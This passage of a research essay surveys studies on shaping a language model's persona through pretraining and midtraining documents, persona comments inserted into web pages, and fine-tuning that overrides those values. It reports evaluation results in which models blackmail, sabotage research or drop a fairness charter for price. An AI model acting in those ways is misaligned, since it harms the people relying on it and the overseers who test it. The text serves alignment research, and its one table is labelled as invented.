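The good examples had a large effect, even on questions that no document had covered. The bad examples had a small effect, limited to questions the documents did cover. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on bad examples was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

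It is less clear that the documents changed a persona. The models' scores for the five main traits on a standard personality test barely changed, and the added documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Choosing between two written options about AI risk is close to what the documents taught, and the models may have learned little else.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) strengthens this doubt. The researchers trained models about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then gave them extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the models still differed in the expected order, though by less. In realistic conversations, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained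 on documents about bad AIs were about equally aligned, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, there was no significant difference on average.

Those two models did not diverge in conversation, as they should have if stories about bad AIs made a bad persona more likely. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents simply made the subject of alignment more prominent. But the test added the documents only late in training, and using more of them or starting earlier might have had a larger effect.

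### Articles or stories?

The synthetic documents resembled short, dense articles. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and it worked much worse. This looks like an effect of genre, but content may also explain it, since the stories were mostly plot and scenery and the AI in them rarely faced the kind of decision used in the test.

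Fiction can work under other conditions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the base models behind some of Anthropic's Claude models on stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Training on only 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misaligned actions in tests where a model is tempted to sabotage research, for example. A larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the models must have generalised from them. Tice and colleagues had suspected that their models were too small to do this.

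### Writing a persona into the corpus

In Synthetic Persona Pretraining (August 2026), Minder and colleagues insert short comments in the voice of a good AI into existing web pages, rather than adding descriptions of such an AI. A model wrote the comments from a constitution of guidelines for the persona, seeing only the part of the page before the insertion point. In an invented example, a page boasting about tricking pensioners might be interrupted by "I find this cruel, because these people trusted the caller", and then continue. A special marker before each comment signals the change of speaker.

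The researchers added comments to every page that a classifier flagged as harmful and to an equal volume of harmless text, together about 10% of all pages. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55% of the training mix. The main experiment compared five models of 3 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. One had the comments throughout pre-training, one only in midtraining, and one in both. The fourth had ordinary pre-training, and the fifth learned nothing from the harmful pages. All five then received the same post-training, in which the Assistant answered in the voice of the comments.

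The models that saw the comments from the start followed the constitution best. In moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, they also chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model with ordinary pre-training. Adding the comments only in midtraining gave no such benefit, although it did make the model resist jailbreaks. In a pair of smaller models, the advantage over ordinary pre-training was only about 2 points, so it may grow with scale.

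This seems to conflict with the results of Tice and colleagues, who got most of their benefit from documents added at the very end of training. The difference may come from the tests, since late training may be enough when the test resembles the documents, but a model may need longer to form values that carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas. Neither study repeated its main training runs, so chance could also have contributed to the difference.

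The benefit in the dilemmas largely disappeared when post-training used the original answers from public chat datasets instead of answers that matched the comments. A register account would attribute the benefit to the voice shared by the comments and the matching answers, which leads the model to treat the Assistant and the commentator as the same speaker. But the matching answers also expressed the same values as the comments, so the experiment changed voice and content together.

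Some of the content did carry over from pre-training alone. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as before. The model with ordinary pre-training never cited it, because it had no chance to learn that the article existed.

### The objection from post-training

Changing the pre-training mix won't matter much if later training overrides its effects. Minder and colleagues note that some developers already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and say they don't know whether their own persona would remain after it. The Assistant's prose also differs from every human register that linguists have compared it with, which suggests that post-training can create ways of writing that were not in the corpus.

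In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that later training can easily override what a model learned from earlier documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by a charter of fairness rules or by price. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples instead favoured the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

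A persona theorist need not be troubled by the size of this effect. In the persona selection model, each example multiplies the odds between two personas by how much better one of them predicts it:

new odds = old odds × P(*y* | *x*, profit-seeker) / P(*y* | *x*, charter-follower)

An example that fits both personas equally well doesn't change the odds between them. But suppose a profit-seeker is twice as likely as a charter-follower to choose the cheaper crew. If the 164 examples counted as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 2¹⁶⁴, or about 10⁴⁹, which is enough to outweigh almost any earlier belief. Further training can therefore override what the model learned from the corpus without refuting the persona view. But defending the view this way means accepting that, in practice, the corpus matters mainly in situations that post-training doesn't cover.

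Reinforcement learning is harder to explain this way. A smaller model trained to imitate the ambiguous examples followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model did. After reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheaper crew. The task gave no evidence for either motive, so something other than evidence about the speaker must have led the models to choose by price. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once and relied mainly on this simple setting, so the result needs repeating.

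Other work found more durable effects. The improvements Kutasov and colleagues obtained from documents persisted through reinforcement learning. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on 41 million tokens of documents about its intended behaviour and then fine-tuned it on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples. The documents reduced misalignment at every fine-tuning size. In both cases, though, the later training didn't contradict the documents.

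### Is there one Assistant to change?

The Assistant may also be too inconsistent to count as one persona. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared models' preferred answers in chat and in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. One model answered "butterfly" 15% of the time in chat and every time in JSON, and 31 of the 44 models gave more generic answers in JSON. The paper calls the two formats registers and concludes that a model has a separate set of preferences for each. Favourite answers are a trivial part of a character, but it would be worrying if values also varied with the format.

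Marks and colleagues' theory allows the Assistant to vary with context, so such variation doesn't contradict it. Skills that no character in the corpus has, such as using Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, don't contradict it either. In their theory, the model learns that the Assistant has this skill.

In the comments on Marks and colleagues' essay, one reader accepts that the Assistant begins as a persona but expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort it gradually. The Assistant might then no longer resemble any character in the corpus, even though it started as one. Another reader objects that the theory could have explained the opposite findings equally well. If insecure code had not caused emergent misalignment, its defenders could have said that most insecure code comes from well-meaning beginners.

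One reply cites a case that the critic agreed was harder to explain both ways. A model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names began to answer other questions as though it were the 19th century, saying for example that the United States had 38 states. Training on old vocabulary alone seems to have led the model to express the period's beliefs, as a register account would predict.

### Separating register from content

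To find out how much register contributes, researchers would have to teach models the same facts and values in different registers. Kutasov and colleagues came close to this by taking documents about Claude's constitution and turning each one into a chat, with an invented question and the lightly reworded document as the answer. Models trained on the original documents knew the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was much smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behaviour.

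This result is evidence against the idea that only text in the Assistant's register changes the Assistant. But the documents were explicitly about Claude, so the chat format wasn't needed to connect them to the Assistant. The experiment also began after ordinary pre-training, and it changed the layout as well as the register.

In one test, Minder and colleagues made a smaller change by writing the inserted comments in the third person instead of the first. The resulting model followed the constitution barely better than one with ordinary pre-training. Pronouns are among the features Biber counted, so this might be an effect of register. However, a speaker who says "I find this cruel" holds a value that one who reports that the constitution forbids cruelty may not share. The third-person comments also no longer matched the post-training answers, which were in the first person.

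A better experiment could start from Tice and colleagues' documents, which already present similar scenarios as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries. Researchers could rewrite each scenario in several of these forms, keeping the facts, the AI's decision and its reasons the same. They would use Biber's features to check that the registers differed, and ask readers to check that the content did not. They would then train each model on one combination of register and content, and give all the models the same post-training. The table shows invented misalignment rates for four such models.

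| Register | AI behaves well | AI behaves badly | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture transcripts | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| News articles | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

Here content changes the rate by 30 points and register changes it by 10, and the effect of each doesn't depend on the other. If the news articles had given 25% and 30% instead, content would change the rate by 30 points in lectures but only 5 in news, so how much the model learned from the same behaviour would depend on the register. A third set of documents, with no AI and no moral choice, would show whether register can change a persona by itself.

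Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, so repeating every combination several times would be expensive. Adding the documents to an existing base model would cost far less. But if Minder and colleagues are right about early training, this could miss an effect that appears only when a model is trained on the documents from the start.
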